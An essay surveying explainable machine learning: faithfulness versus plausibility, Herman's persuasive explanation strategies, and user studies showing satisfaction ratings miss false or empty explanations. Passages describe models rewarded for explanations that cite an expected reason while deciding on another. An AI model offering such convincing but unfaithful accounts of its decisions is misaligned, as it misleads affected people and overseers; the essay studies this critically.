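# How Tuning Explanations to User Satisfaction Brings Human Bias into Accounts of AI Models

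## Describing a model and convincing its user

A machine-learning model learns its rules from past examples, and the result is often too large or complicated for anyone to follow. Explainable machine learning is research into why a model gave a particular output, which lenders, hospitals and courts all have reasons to want to know. Researchers often judge an explanation by asking people whether it satisfies or convinces them, but people can be satisfied or convinced by an explanation that gives the wrong reason.

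In an invented example, a bank uses a model to decide on loans. Of 1,000 applicants, 300 live in postcodes that the model has learned to associate with default. The model refuses those 300 and approves everyone else. It does not use income, but poorer people tend to live in those postcodes, and 270 of the 300 refused applicants earn less than £25,000 a year, compared with 30 of the 700 approved. One refused applicant, who earns £22,000, asks why the bank turned her down. The bank could tell her that the reason was her postcode or that her income was too low. Suppose she prefers the second answer, because it fits what she thinks lenders care about and gives her something to work on.

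The income answer is also false, because if she finds a job at £30,000 and applies again from the same address, the model will refuse her again. But the answer has some basis, since a rule that refuses everyone under £25,000 reaches the same decision as the model for 940 of the 1,000 applicants.

Both answers are *explanations*, meaning simple models, pictures or texts that someone offers as an account of why a more complex model gives its outputs. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does (many papers call it fidelity). *Plausibility* is how well an explanation agrees with what people expect, or with the reason they would give themselves. *User satisfaction* is users' rating of how well an explanation lets them understand a system. The postcode answer is the faithful one, but the income answer is more plausible and satisfies users more.

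In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) made the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility central to their advice on evaluation and called it dangerous to conflate the two. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning, and has no way to notice if it isn't. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who need the explanation don't already understand the model, so their opinion of it can only measure plausibility. The loan example hides this difficulty because its inventor knows how the model works. With real models, researchers have to rely on indirect tests, which can give conflicting results, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

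Researchers distinguish less carefully between plausibility and satisfaction. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg with defining plausibility as human satisfaction, although they wrote "how convincing the interpretation is to humans". In *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Yang, Du and Hu (2019) group satisfaction, comprehensibility and agreement with human annotations under "persuasibility". Plausibility and satisfaction are worth keeping apart because researchers can measure plausibility by comparing an explanation with the evidence that annotators marked, without asking anyone how satisfied they are. A user may also be satisfied with an explanation that tells her something she did not expect.

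Plausibility also depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots the flawed reasoning. A credit analyst who knew how well postcodes predict default might find the postcode answer plausible.

For loans, at least, regulators don't let a lender replace the true reason for a refusal with a more comfortable one. Under CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on notices of credit refusal, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored. The lender must disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness. European law also requires the explanation to be clear.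 The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) is a press release on the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company refused a €10-a-month contract. The court ruled that the company behind an automated credit score must describe the procedure "actually applied" in a way the person can understand, and that handing over the algorithm would not be enough. It suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which the income answer fails to do.

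### Readable models and added explanations

The bank's model in the example is so simple that printing its list of postcodes would make a separate explanation unnecessary. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished this kind of transparency, where a person can follow how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which describes a finished model without necessarily showing its mechanism. Post-hoc methods are attractive because the developer can keep an opaque model and whatever accuracy it brings.

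Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that this is a bad trade-off for serious decisions. An added explanation cannot match the original model perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the original. It must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. Rudin also disputes that opaque models are much more accurate when the data consist of meaningful features. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool widely used in US courts to predict re-arrest from more than 130 factors. She reports that a model of three if-then rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts equally well.

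Lipton notes that even models in a readable form, such as rule lists and decision trees, become impossible for anyone to follow when they are long or deep enough. Researchers also disagree about models with built-in explanations. Yang and colleagues hold that these explanations are faithful by construction, and they include attention weights, the numbers by which some neural networks set how much each part of the input counts. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that someone has to check, and they give attention as an example of a claim that later work threw into doubt. Their position seems safer, because rules that make a model's decisions also explain them, while an attention weight is part of a much larger calculation and may or may not explain the result.

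### Herman's distinction

Most of the worry about user satisfaction concerns explanations added afterwards, because there the developer has a choice of what to show. Bernease Herman, a data scientist at the University of Washington, gave the choice its vocabulary. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, starts from the form of an explanation, such as a decision tree fewer than ten levels deep. A *descriptive explanation strategy* is a method that makes the explanation as faithful as that form allows. Such methods often minimise the mean squared error between the outputs of the model, $f$, and those of the explanation, $g$, over a set of $n$ inputs:

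$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i)-g(x_i)\bigr)^2$$

In the loan case, suppose the explanation takes the form of a rule about a single fact, with refusals coded as 1 and approvals as 0. The postcode rule has an error of 0. The income rule disagrees with the model on 60 of 1,000 applicants, so its error is 0.06. A descriptive strategy picks the postcode rule. A *persuasive explanation strategy* gives up some faithfulness to suit users' preferences, knowledge or limits, so it might pick the income rule, despite the larger error, because applicants prefer that answer.

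A descriptive explanation can only be as accurate as its form allows. If a model combines postcode with age and length of employment, even the best single-fact rule will misdescribe it. The formula also compares only outputs. If all 300 people in the listed postcodes, and nobody else, had earned under £25,000, the income rule would also score 0, and we could not tell from the error which fact the model used. Rudin makes this point about COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica approximated the tool with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an approximation can match the predictions using a feature the tool doesn't use. Agreement on outputs is evidence that an explanation is faithful, but it is weaker evidence than it looks when the possible reasons are correlated.

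Persuasion in Herman's sense need not involve deceit. Herman says one of the most common persuasive treatments is limiting an explanation's complexity so that people can understand it. The definitions are slightly inconsistent here, because a size limit can be part of the chosen form, which would make the best small tree descriptive, yet elsewhere Herman treats size as a persuasive feature. Descriptive explanations serve transparency, and persuasive ones serve trust and comprehension, all of which people call ethical aims. Herman asks, but does not answer, when it becomes unethical to manipulate an explanation to persuade users better.

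### When the user's picture is wrong

Herman is more concerned with unintended drift than with deliberate changes, such as a bank knowingly swapping postcode for income. Developers usually build explanation methods to optimise something simple, such as a close fit with few rules, but then evaluate them on people, whose scores depend on much more. Herman's term *implicit human cognitive bias* covers the human traits and expectations that affect how an explanation scores without being stated in its objective. Some of these vary with the user's expertise, and others may be common to everybody. For example, applicants' beliefs about lenders can decide which of two methods wins a user study, even if nothing in the bank's software mentions those beliefs.

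Herman's central claim is therefore that when users have a poor picture of the model, their evaluations can at some point "reward similarity to the faulty user model", even as the explanation becomes less faithful. By contrast, a loan officer who knew that the model went by postcode would mark down an explanation that cited income, and her ratings would push explanations towards the truth. The danger comes from users who know little about the model, and they are also the people who most need an explanation. Herman adds that this is less of a concern in other fields. In machine translation, the goal is more or less to match what humans would produce, whereas an explanation has to be accurate about the model.

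Lipton had raised this worry a year earlier, cautioning against post-hoc explanations "optimized to placate subjective demands", which could be plausible but misleading whether or not anyone intended it. He compared this to college admissions and hiring, where appeals to "leadership" or "originality" have often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Herman added a mechanism by which well-meant evaluation could produce such misleading explanations.

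Herman's position paper proposes writing users' expectations into the objective, suggests that publication would spread the bias, and recommends separating the accurate account from its presentation, but it contains no experiments. Even for its premise that people better understand and trust models that match their expectations, the paper says only that "studies have shown" this and cites none.

So each link needs its own evidence. People must rate an explanation higher when it matches their expectations, and those expectations must be wrong often enough to matter. Developers must choose or train explanations by these ratings, and the explanations that win must be less faithful than the ones they beat. Any of these could fail on its own: users might see through a wrong explanation after watching the model make a few decisions, or developers might check faithfulness first and consult users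 only about layout. Work on the separate links came slowly. In 2021, four years after Herman, *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* examined belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion, and warned that ignoring it in user studies can mislead researchers about which explanation method is best. Its authors knew of no earlier work in language processing on how this bias interacts with human evaluation of explanations.

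Many readers will have met a narrower version of Herman's argument in *Explaining Explanations*, a survey of the field by Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018). They report Herman as warning that human evaluations carry "a strong and specific bias towards simpler descriptions", and that relying on them can lead researchers to build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. They call it unethical to raise people's trust with a simplified description whose limits they cannot understand. That concern is fair, but Herman's goes beyond simplification. In the loan case both answers name a single fact, so a taste for simplicity gives no reason to prefer income over postcode. Herman even allows that the favoured explanation may be the more complex one. An applicant who believes that lenders weigh income, savings and job history together might prefer an account listing all three to the one word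 "postcode", though it would be longer and less faithful. Gilpin and colleagues want systems to offer more detailed descriptions as well as simple ones, which helps a reader who has been told too little but may only give more detail about the wrong reason to a reader who has been misinformed.

### A biased account and a biased model

Tuning an explanation to satisfy users does not change the model. A developer fits Herman's explanation systems to an existing model, and the bank's model goes on refusing people by postcode whatever explanation they receive. Only the explanation is biased towards what people already believe.

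Human expectations can also change the model itself. Suppose the bank responds to complaints by retraining its model with a reward for every explanation that points to income. The model may come to rely on income, in which case the explanation is true and the way the bank makes decisions has moved closer to what people expect. This could be an improvement, if income is what ought to count, or it could make the model worse at predicting default. Alternatively, the model may keep using postcode while its explanations point to income, so that the explanations are biased again and the bias is harder to detect than before.

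User ratings cannot distinguish these outcomes because the applicant sees the same sentence in each. Gilpin and colleagues describe the same problem in systems that produce their own explanations. An unreasonable explanation may mean that the system reasons badly or that its explanation generator does, and a reasonable one may hide the fact that the system follows unreasonable rules. Language models that explain their own answers are a difficult case because the same model writes the answer and the explanation, and Herrewijnen and colleagues note that asking for an explanation may change the decision.

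The two kinds of bias therefore call for different experiments. A researcher can find a biased account by holding the model fixed and comparing explanations of it. To find a changed model, she has to compare its decisions before and after retraining, on cases where the rival reasons lead to different decisions. In the bank's data, those cases are the 30 better-paid people in the listed postcodes and the 30 low earners outside them. The two rules give the same decision for the other 940 applicants, so those cases can't show which rule the model follows.

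## What users find satisfying and what their ratings miss

Researchers who want users' opinions of an explanation usually give them a questionnaire. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, drew up one that is still in use, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. After working with a system and reading its explanations, users mark their agreement, from 1 to 5, with eight statements, which run roughly as follows:

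- From the explanation, I understand how the tool works.
- The explanation is satisfying.
- It has enough detail.
- It seems complete.
- It tells me how to use the tool.
- It is useful to my goals.
- It shows me how accurate the tool is.
- It lets me judge when to trust the tool and when not to.

A user can rate all eight statements without knowing whether the explanation is true. A loan applicant who is wrongly told that her income was too low may strongly agree that she understands the decision, that the explanation is complete and that it helps her towards a loan. She would be mistaken each time, but the scale is only meant to record how she feels. The seventh statement concerns the accuracy of the tool, not of the explanation. A bank could correctly tell her how accurately its model predicts default and still give her the wrong reason for the refusal.

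Hoffman and colleagues did test the scale. They asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction, and found reasonable agreement. Then eight students and junior researchers used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of how cruise control works, how phones find directions and how computers predict hurricanes. The good explanations scored higher, though with p < .08 the result misses the usual 5% threshold. (The printed F value of .455 is far too small for that p-value and may be a slip for 4.55, which would fit.)

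Even a clear result would not have shown that raters can spot a false explanation, because the bad versions were sparse and had irrelevant details as well as some errors, and any of these faults could have lowered the ratings. According to one bad version, computers predict a hurricane's path by looking up the path that past hurricanes most often took from the same place. This explanation is easy to follow and sounds sensible, so someone who had never heard of mathematical models of the atmosphere would have little reason to give it a low rating.

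Hoffman and colleagues recommend measuring users' trust and performance as well as their satisfaction, and testing their *mental models*, meaning their understanding of the system. They hypothesize that satisfying explanations lead to good mental models. A researcher who measures only satisfaction assumes this hypothesis is true.

The answers also depend on who is rating. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, gave the scale to ten novices and ten machine-learning experts who had tried the explanation tools in DashAI, a program for building models without writing code. Novices mostly agreed that the explanations were useful, accurate and trustworthy. Experts were more critical, especially of the level of detail and completeness, although the overall difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.082). The study measured task completion, satisfaction and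 trust in the system, but not faithfulness, so we can't tell which group judged the explanations better.

### Why some rules seem convincing

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge evidence. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) applies their findings to explanations written as if-then rules. The review focuses on rules because developers can convert many kinds of model into them and often use them to explain models that nobody can read directly. It covers twenty cognitive biases, or systematic errors of judgement, several of which could make a rule more convincing without making it better.

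One bias is to trust a percentage without considering how many cases it is based on. Kliegr and colleagues invent two rules about films. Among films released in 2006, 80% of those in English have good ratings, as do 90% of those by the director John Smith. If the data hold 1,000 films, the first rule covers 100 of them and the second only 10. Most people would be drawn to the 90%. But if two of Smith's nine successes had turned out badly, his figure would fall to 70%, while the same change would lower the figure for English films only from 80% to 78%. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98% for Smith's films and from 71% to 87% for the English ones. In an experiment their review describes, only 22% of participants saw that days when over 60% of the babies born are boys will be more common at a small hospital than at a large one. Kliegr and colleagues suggest writing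 "80 out of 100" instead of a percentage, because people make fewer mistakes with counts.

People can overestimate how many cases a longer rule covers. Suppose each condition in a rule holds in 80% of cases, independently of the others. Two conditions hold together in $0.8^2 = 64\%$ of cases and three in $0.8^3 \approx 51\%$. Many people seem to average the probabilities instead of multiplying them, and the average is 80% however many conditions there are. Someone who averages will therefore miss that adding a third condition removes a fifth of the cases covered by the first two. In one experiment, simple averaging accounted for about 49% of the variation in people's judgements of combined probabilities.

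Even the word "and" can be misread. In the bank's data, 270 people live in the listed postcodes and earn less than £25,000. Some readers will take that description to cover all 330 people in either group, as in "he invited friends and colleagues to the party". When Hertwig and colleagues asked participants to shade a diagram to show what they took "and" to mean, about a quarter shaded both groups in full and not just the overlap. To these readers, each added condition seems to make a rule apply to more people, when it actually applies to fewer.

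All three errors concern how strong or how broad a rule is, and they could inflate a faithful rule as easily as an unfaithful one. Confirmation bias is closer to Herman's concern. If the loan applicant believes that the bank goes by income, she might check what happened to low earners. The bank refused 270 of the 300 people earning under £25,000, which seems to support her theory and makes the other 30 look like exceptions. She would learn more from better-paid people in the listed postcodes, all of whom the bank refused, but people tend to examine the cases where they expect their theory to hold. Kliegr and colleagues acknowledge that this is often a sensible way to test an idea, but they expect an analyst with a prior theory to pick out the rules that agree with it and disregard the rest. The tendency isn't fixed. In one experiment they report, instructions to look for evidence on both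 sides reduced the share of participants showing a closely related bias from 50% to 27.5%.

The review contains no experiments on machine-learning explanations, and Kliegr and colleagues say such experiments should follow. Most of their evidence comes from people solving short puzzles on subjects such as hospitals and bank tellers. An analyst who works with rules every day may make fewer of these mistakes, though according to the review, even psychologists who knew statistics gave too little weight to sample size.

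### Do people prefer shorter explanations?

Machine-learning researchers often assume that shorter rules are easier to interpret, and Gilpin and colleagues read Herman as warning about a bias towards simplicity. Kliegr and colleagues had questioned the assumption about shorter rules in earlier work. One objection is that a rule's length doesn't reflect its meaning, including whether it agrees with what experts already know.

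Their review gives reasons to expect either preference. People who misread "and" will tend to favour longer rules, and so will people who think more information must help even when it is irrelevant. Longer rules can also fit a small group in the data closely, which gives them high percentages that impress readers. But one condition that seems barely connected to the outcome can make a whole rule less plausible. Adding "and savings under £1,000" to the income rule might make it more convincing, while adding "and applied on a Tuesday" would probably make it less convincing.

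Some experiments outside machine learning suggest that people prefer longer explanations. Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, describe a study by Zemla and colleagues in which people preferred explanations of everyday phenomena that combined several causes to those that gave only one. Participants tended to feel that something important was missing until they had heard all the obvious causes, even if the added causes were false. This is more worrying than a preference for brevity, because a short explanation may leave out part of what a model does, but a developer who pads an explanation with the causes people expect is adding things that the model doesn't do.

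### Advice that seems realistic

Domnich and colleagues studied *counterfactual explanations*, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the result. In one example, a 31-year-old divorced woman with a high-school education works 20 hours a week and earns less than average. The explanation is that she would need a bachelor's degree to earn more than average. The researchers had 206 people rate 30 such scenarios for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities, and kept the answers of the 196 who passed checks for attention and comprehension. They then fitted a linear model to predict each person's satisfaction from that person's other seven ratings.

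Feasibility and trust predicted satisfaction most strongly. Feasibility meant whether the suggested change was realistic, and trust meant the belief that it would bring about the promised result. With the other ratings held equal, an extra point for either went with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction on a six-point scale, compared with 0.17 for completeness. Consistency mattered less, fairness added almost nothing, and understandability had a slightly negative effect. The seven ratings together accounted for about 76% of the variation in satisfaction, or 58% without feasibility and trust.

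It is reasonable to want advice that is feasible and trustworthy, but the raters could not test the advice, so a high trust rating was a guess about how the model would behave. The analysis includes no measure of whether the suggested change would have altered the model's output. In the loan case, finding a job at £30,000 may seem realistic, and most people would expect it to help. The income answer could therefore score well on feasibility and trust, the two qualities that best predict satisfaction, even though the advice it implies would fail.

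The 76% figure probably makes satisfaction look easier to explain than it is. The same person gave all eight ratings of a scenario, so someone who liked an explanation could have rated it higher on everything. Domnich and colleagues found that feasibility, consistency, completeness, trust and fairness largely rose and fell together, and they suggest that people form a single general impression of quality. If so, we can't conclude that making an explanation more feasible would raise satisfaction by as much as the model predicts. A better test would change one quality of an explanation at a time and show the versions to different people.

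The study also gives limited support to either side of the argument about length. People rated complexity from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex), with 0 as the ideal, and the scenarios they found most satisfying clustered near 0. The linear model's small positive coefficient for complexity is weak evidence, because a linear model is badly suited to a preference that peaks in the middle. Domnich and colleagues conclude only that extra detail need not make people less satisfied. How much detail is enough may also depend on the reader, since people with medical or machine-learning backgrounds rated the scenarios differently from others.

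### Explanations without information

Researchers can also find out what ratings miss by giving people *placebic explanations*, sentences that have the form of an explanation but give the user no new information. The term comes from a 1978 paper by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people would accept an uninformative excuse for a small inconvenience. In a small 2019 study, Eiband and colleagues tested placebic explanations in a prototype app that recommended food and found that they raised trust about as much as real explanations did.

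Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested the idea with chess. They recruited online workers who knew the rules and gave each up to ten practice puzzles, then five test puzzles to solve without help. The puzzles involved forks, where one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, where a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. During practice, a computer assistant recommended the best move. One group received only the recommendation. A second group also received a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which the recommendation already implied. A third group received the recommendation with what the researchers call an *actionable* explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

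The score for each puzzle rewarded both speed and accuracy:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves} \times \text{seconds}}}$$

Every puzzle needed two correct moves, so someone who solved one without a mistake would score 0.129 if it took 30 seconds and 0.102 if it took 48. The researchers excluded attempts that were unfinished, took more than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. This removed 163 of the 371 test attempts and left 70 people in the test results.

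| Explanation | People in the test results | Mean practice score | Mean test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebic | 25 | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Actionable | 25 | 0.126 | 0.129 |

The placebic group did best in practice, significantly better than the group with no explanations, but did worst in the test. The actionable group kept its score up when the help stopped, and did significantly better in the test than the placebic group (p = 0.024). A researcher who had only the survey would have had no reason to choose the actionable explanations. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements about the experience, and the three groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction with the practice (p = 0.504), satisfaction with the assistant (p = 0.851) or how much they thought the explanations had helped (p = 0.213).

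The absence of a significant difference is not enough to support the hypothesis that placebic and actionable explanations satisfy people equally, although Shymanski and colleagues say the data support it. Between 29 and 35 people in each group answered the survey, so it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was fairly large, around 0.7 standard deviations. It could have missed a smaller preference for the actionable explanations.

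The results also don't support the study's motivating claim that almost any explanation satisfies people more than none. The researchers say in the abstract that they demonstrated this, but they concede in the discussion that placebic explanations were not significantly more satisfying than no explanation. If anything, the group without explanations seemed the most satisfied. The researchers suspect that their design was partly to blame, because most of the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared, which may have annoyed people. The actionable group's advantage over the group with no explanations was not significant either.

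The experiment's most important limit for the question of faithfulness is that the researchers wrote all the explanations themselves. They explained why a move was good, not how the chess program had found it, and even the placebic sentences, though useless, were true. The experiment can therefore show that people's ratings don't distinguish a helpful explanation from an empty one, but not that people would rate a false account of a model as highly as a true one.

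### A larger study with a different result

Later in 2025, the same researchers repeated the comparison with a better design in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025). They recruited 189 people, in three groups of 63, and asked them to choose the age at which imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. The best age depends on things like the person's lifespan and marital status. A placebic explanation might be that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run", while the actionable one would add that a person with a long lifespan gains from the larger monthly payments that come with waiting.

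In the test, the actionable group's choices were off by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group with no explanations. This time the researchers also properly tested whether the actionable and placebic groups' ratings were equal, meaning that they differed by less than half a point on the seven-point scale. Satisfaction with the assistant met that standard, though only just (p = 0.048). For satisfaction with the practice, and for how much people thought the explanations helped, the researchers could show neither a difference nor equality. Placebic explanations again did not make people more satisfied than no explanation did.

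Some ratings did track performance. People who made smaller errors in the test were more satisfied with the practice (correlation with error of −0.39) and thought better of the explanations (−0.32). Satisfaction with the assistant had almost no relation to error. Shymanski and colleagues take this as further evidence against satisfaction ratings, since people seemed to be rating their own success rather than the quality of the explanation.

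A more favourable reading is that ratings may be more informative when people have seen the consequences of relying on an explanation. Participants filled in the survey after the test, which had shown them their error and bonus payment after every answer. They therefore had good evidence when they rated the statement that practice had prepared them well for the test, but they needed no such evidence to say how much they enjoyed the assistant. If a bank surveys the loan applicant on the day of her first refusal, it will learn only whether she liked the income answer. She would know more about that answer after a second refusal.

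In Shymanski and colleagues' summary, earlier studies of placebic explanations had conflicting results. Pias and colleagues found that these explanations made people much more likely to agree with an AI classifier than no explanation did. Bingjie Liu found that they increased trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when they thought a machine had. In an image recognition experiment, Nourani and colleagues found that people distinguished meaningful explanations from meaningless ones, and that explanations that went against users' expectations could lower their opinion of the model's accuracy. This last result is the most relevant to Herman's premise, because the chess and pension experiments varied how much information an explanation gave, not whether it agreed with what people already believed.

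### Ratings and real decisions

Concern about subjective ratings dates back to at least 2020, when *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared people's preferences with how well they made decisions. Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food, and a simulated AI assessed whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. It was wrong about a quarter of the plates. Some of its explanations showed four photographs of plates it had classed as similar, and others listed the ingredients it had detected.

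In one experiment, participants had to predict what the AI would decide, and they trusted and preferred explanations that showed photographs of supposedly similar plates. In another, they had to judge the fat content themselves with the AI's help, and they trusted and preferred ingredient lists, but they were better at noticing the AI's mistakes when they had the photographs. In one case, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and comparing the plate with those in the photographs revealed the mistake.

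A developer who picked the explanation that people preferred while making real decisions would therefore have picked the one that left them worse at catching errors. Asking people during the prediction task would have led to the opposite choice. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who have to predict an AI's output must pay attention to its explanations, whereas people making a decision can ignore them. Because the AI was simulated, the study did not test whether people prefer unfaithful explanations of a real model. Buçinca and colleagues do cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani that comes closer. Its participants were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when they saw misleading explanations as when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias.

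### Guessing what an agent wants

In most of these studies, people rated explanations but had no definite fact about a model to get right or wrong. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested people on such a fact in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program, or *agent*, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. One agent learned to eat dots, another to eat energy pills and ghosts, a third to survive, and the fourth to lose a life as quickly as possible. They then showed 100 people explanations of an agent's behaviour and asked which goal the agent was pursuing.

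Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. People were right 53.0% of the time when the explanation was a video of the agent in a similar situation during training. They were right 34.9% of the time with a summary of the rewards the agent expected, but much of that came from the agent that was trying to lose, the only one with negative rewards. Accuracy was 28.7% with a written description of the agent's next move and 22.5% with an image highlighting the parts of the screen that most influenced that move. With the highlighted images, the most popular answer was wrong for all four agents.

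After using each kind of explanation, people rated how well they had understood it and how easy it had been to identify the goal. Towers and colleagues report that neither rating correlated with accuracy, although elsewhere in the paper they call the relationship weak. They also asked people how confident they were in each answer. More confident answers were more often right with the videos but more often wrong with the written descriptions of the next move, so a developer couldn't make confidence a reliable guide to accuracy simply by discounting everyone's.

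People's expectations may have contributed to their wrong answers. Each of the four goals was correct for 100 of the 400 questions about written descriptions, but people chose survival 144 times, eating dots 111 times, losing a life 86 times, and eating energy pills and ghosts 59 times. Towers and colleagues suggest that people preferred to believe an agent was trying to do something sensible, which would mean they read their own assumptions into the explanations. The counts only partly fit that idea, because eating energy pills and ghosts is also a sensible way to play, yet people chose it least often.

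## Choosing explanations by what users prefer

Once a developer knows which explanations users like, she can let their preferences decide what they see. The most direct way is to put users' expectations into the formula that produces the explanation. Herman proposed doing this with a term for *user conviction*, meaning how far a person or group trusts their own judgement over the explanation's. Conviction, $C$, is a number from 0 to 1. It multiplies the squared gap between the output the user expects, $u$, and the output the explanation gives, $g$:

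$$C\sum_{i}\bigl(u(x_i)-g(x_i)\bigr)^2$$

Herman means developers to add this term to an existing objective, but doesn't work out the result. As an illustration, add it to the squared error of a descriptive strategy, which measures the gap between the explanation and the model, $f$. For each input, the developer then minimises

$$(f-g)^2 + C(u-g)^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $g$ to zero gives $-2(f-g)-2C(u-g)=0$, and therefore

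$$g=\frac{f+Cu}{1+C}.$$

The best explanation by this standard is a weighted average of what the model does and what the user expects. When $C$ is 0, the explanation matches the model, and when $C$ is 1, it lies halfway between the two.

Suppose the model's output is the feature $x_1$, while the user believes it is $x_2$, and the two features are independent with variance 1. With $C=0.5$, the explanation is $0.67x_1+0.33x_2$, which gives a third of the weight to a feature that the model ignores. Its error is $(x_1-x_2)/3$, with a mean square of $2/9$, so the explanation still accounts for 78% of the variance in the model's output. A developer who looked only at that percentage might think the explanation was a slightly rough but unbiased approximation.

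In general, the explanation differs from the model by $\frac{C}{1+C}(f-u)$. It is therefore fully faithful when the user's picture of the model is correct, however certain she is, and most distorted when she is certain of a wrong theory.

The same formula is safer when the explanation can't blend two answers, as in the loan example, where it has to name a single fact. The postcode rule matches the model exactly but disagrees with the applicant's income theory on 60 of 1,000 people, so its loss is $0.06C$. The income rule matches her theory exactly, so its loss is 0.06, its error against the model. The postcode rule therefore has the lower loss for any $C$ below 1. Herman's upper limit on $C$ thus prevents the developer from replacing the truth with the user's theory, as long as the true answer is one of the options.

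Herman offers the term as a remedy for hidden bias. A developer can see $C$, argue about it and set it to zero, which she can't do with a bias that enters unnoticed through user studies. Herman also warns that any human trait the developer leaves out of the formula will still affect the scores unseen, that finding out what each user knows takes a lot of work and is never complete, and that it is hard to optimise for several goals at once.

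### Searching among accurate models

Developers rarely have a formula for what people find easy or agreeable, but they can test explanations on people and let the results guide a search. An early example is by Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, who looked for the model $M$ that would maximise

$$p(X\mid M)\,p(M).$$

The first factor is high when the model fits the data, $X$. The second, the *prior*, is a preference for some models over others regardless of the data. Researchers usually fix the prior themselves, for example by favouring short decision trees. Lage and colleagues estimated it by showing people a tree and a case, and timing how long they took to work out the tree's prediction. For a case $x$, the tree's score was

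$$\text{HIS}(x,M)=\max\bigl(0,\;T_{\max}-\bar{T}(x,M)\bigr),$$

where HIS stands for human interpretability score, $\bar{T}$ is the average response time and $T_{\max}$ is a cap. If the cap were 60 seconds, a tree that took people 20 seconds would score 40, and one that took them 35 seconds would score 25. The prior is proportional to the average score over all cases.

Lage and colleagues trained hundreds of trees on each dataset and considered only those above an accuracy threshold, such as 95% for telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. They treated all of these trees as equally accurate, so only people's response times mattered after that. Testing every tree on people was impractical, so they used a statistical model to estimate response times for untested trees from those of similar trees, and to choose which tree to test next.

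They ran ten rounds of this search with machine-learning researchers. Seven people tested each tree for predicting income from census data, and nine tested each tree for mushrooms. Response times fell over the rounds, but with so few people the differences were not statistically significant. Practice probably explains only a little of the fall, since someone who took the same quiz ten times got only about two seconds faster. The search ended with a tree that had the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for mushrooms, but one that used the fewest features for the census data, so no single measure of simplicity would have worked for both.

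This method favors trees that people can use quickly, whether or not they like them. A person can quickly follow a tree that she thinks is nonsense. The method could even favor a tree that people quickly misread, although participants answered more than 85% of the questions correctly. The search also selects the model itself, so people read the same tree that makes the predictions, and their influence on the choice can't make the explanation unfaithful.

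*Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) used people's opinions in a similar way. The researchers asked people how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one about customers leaving a phone company and the other about smoking. They then built two models for each dataset. One used the five features that predicted best. The other used the five features that people had rated easiest to understand from a slightly longer list of good predictors. For smoking, both models used height, gender and haemoglobin. The first also used serum creatinine and GTP, two measurements from blood tests, while the second used age and weight instead. The two models were equally accurate, at about 75.5% averaged over smokers and non-smokers.

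The researchers explained individual predictions with SHAP, a common method of feature attribution, and turned the results into sentences. When 60 people compared explanations from the two smoking models side by side, they said they understood the understandable model's explanation better in 200 of 300 comparisons. The result for the phone company's models was 185 of 300. But when another 59 people rated the explanations one at a time, on a scale from 10 to 50, the ratings differed by 0.08 points for the smoking models and 1.03 for the phone company's, and neither difference was significant. Whether a developer finds a preference may therefore depend on whether users compare explanations side by side or rate them one at a time.

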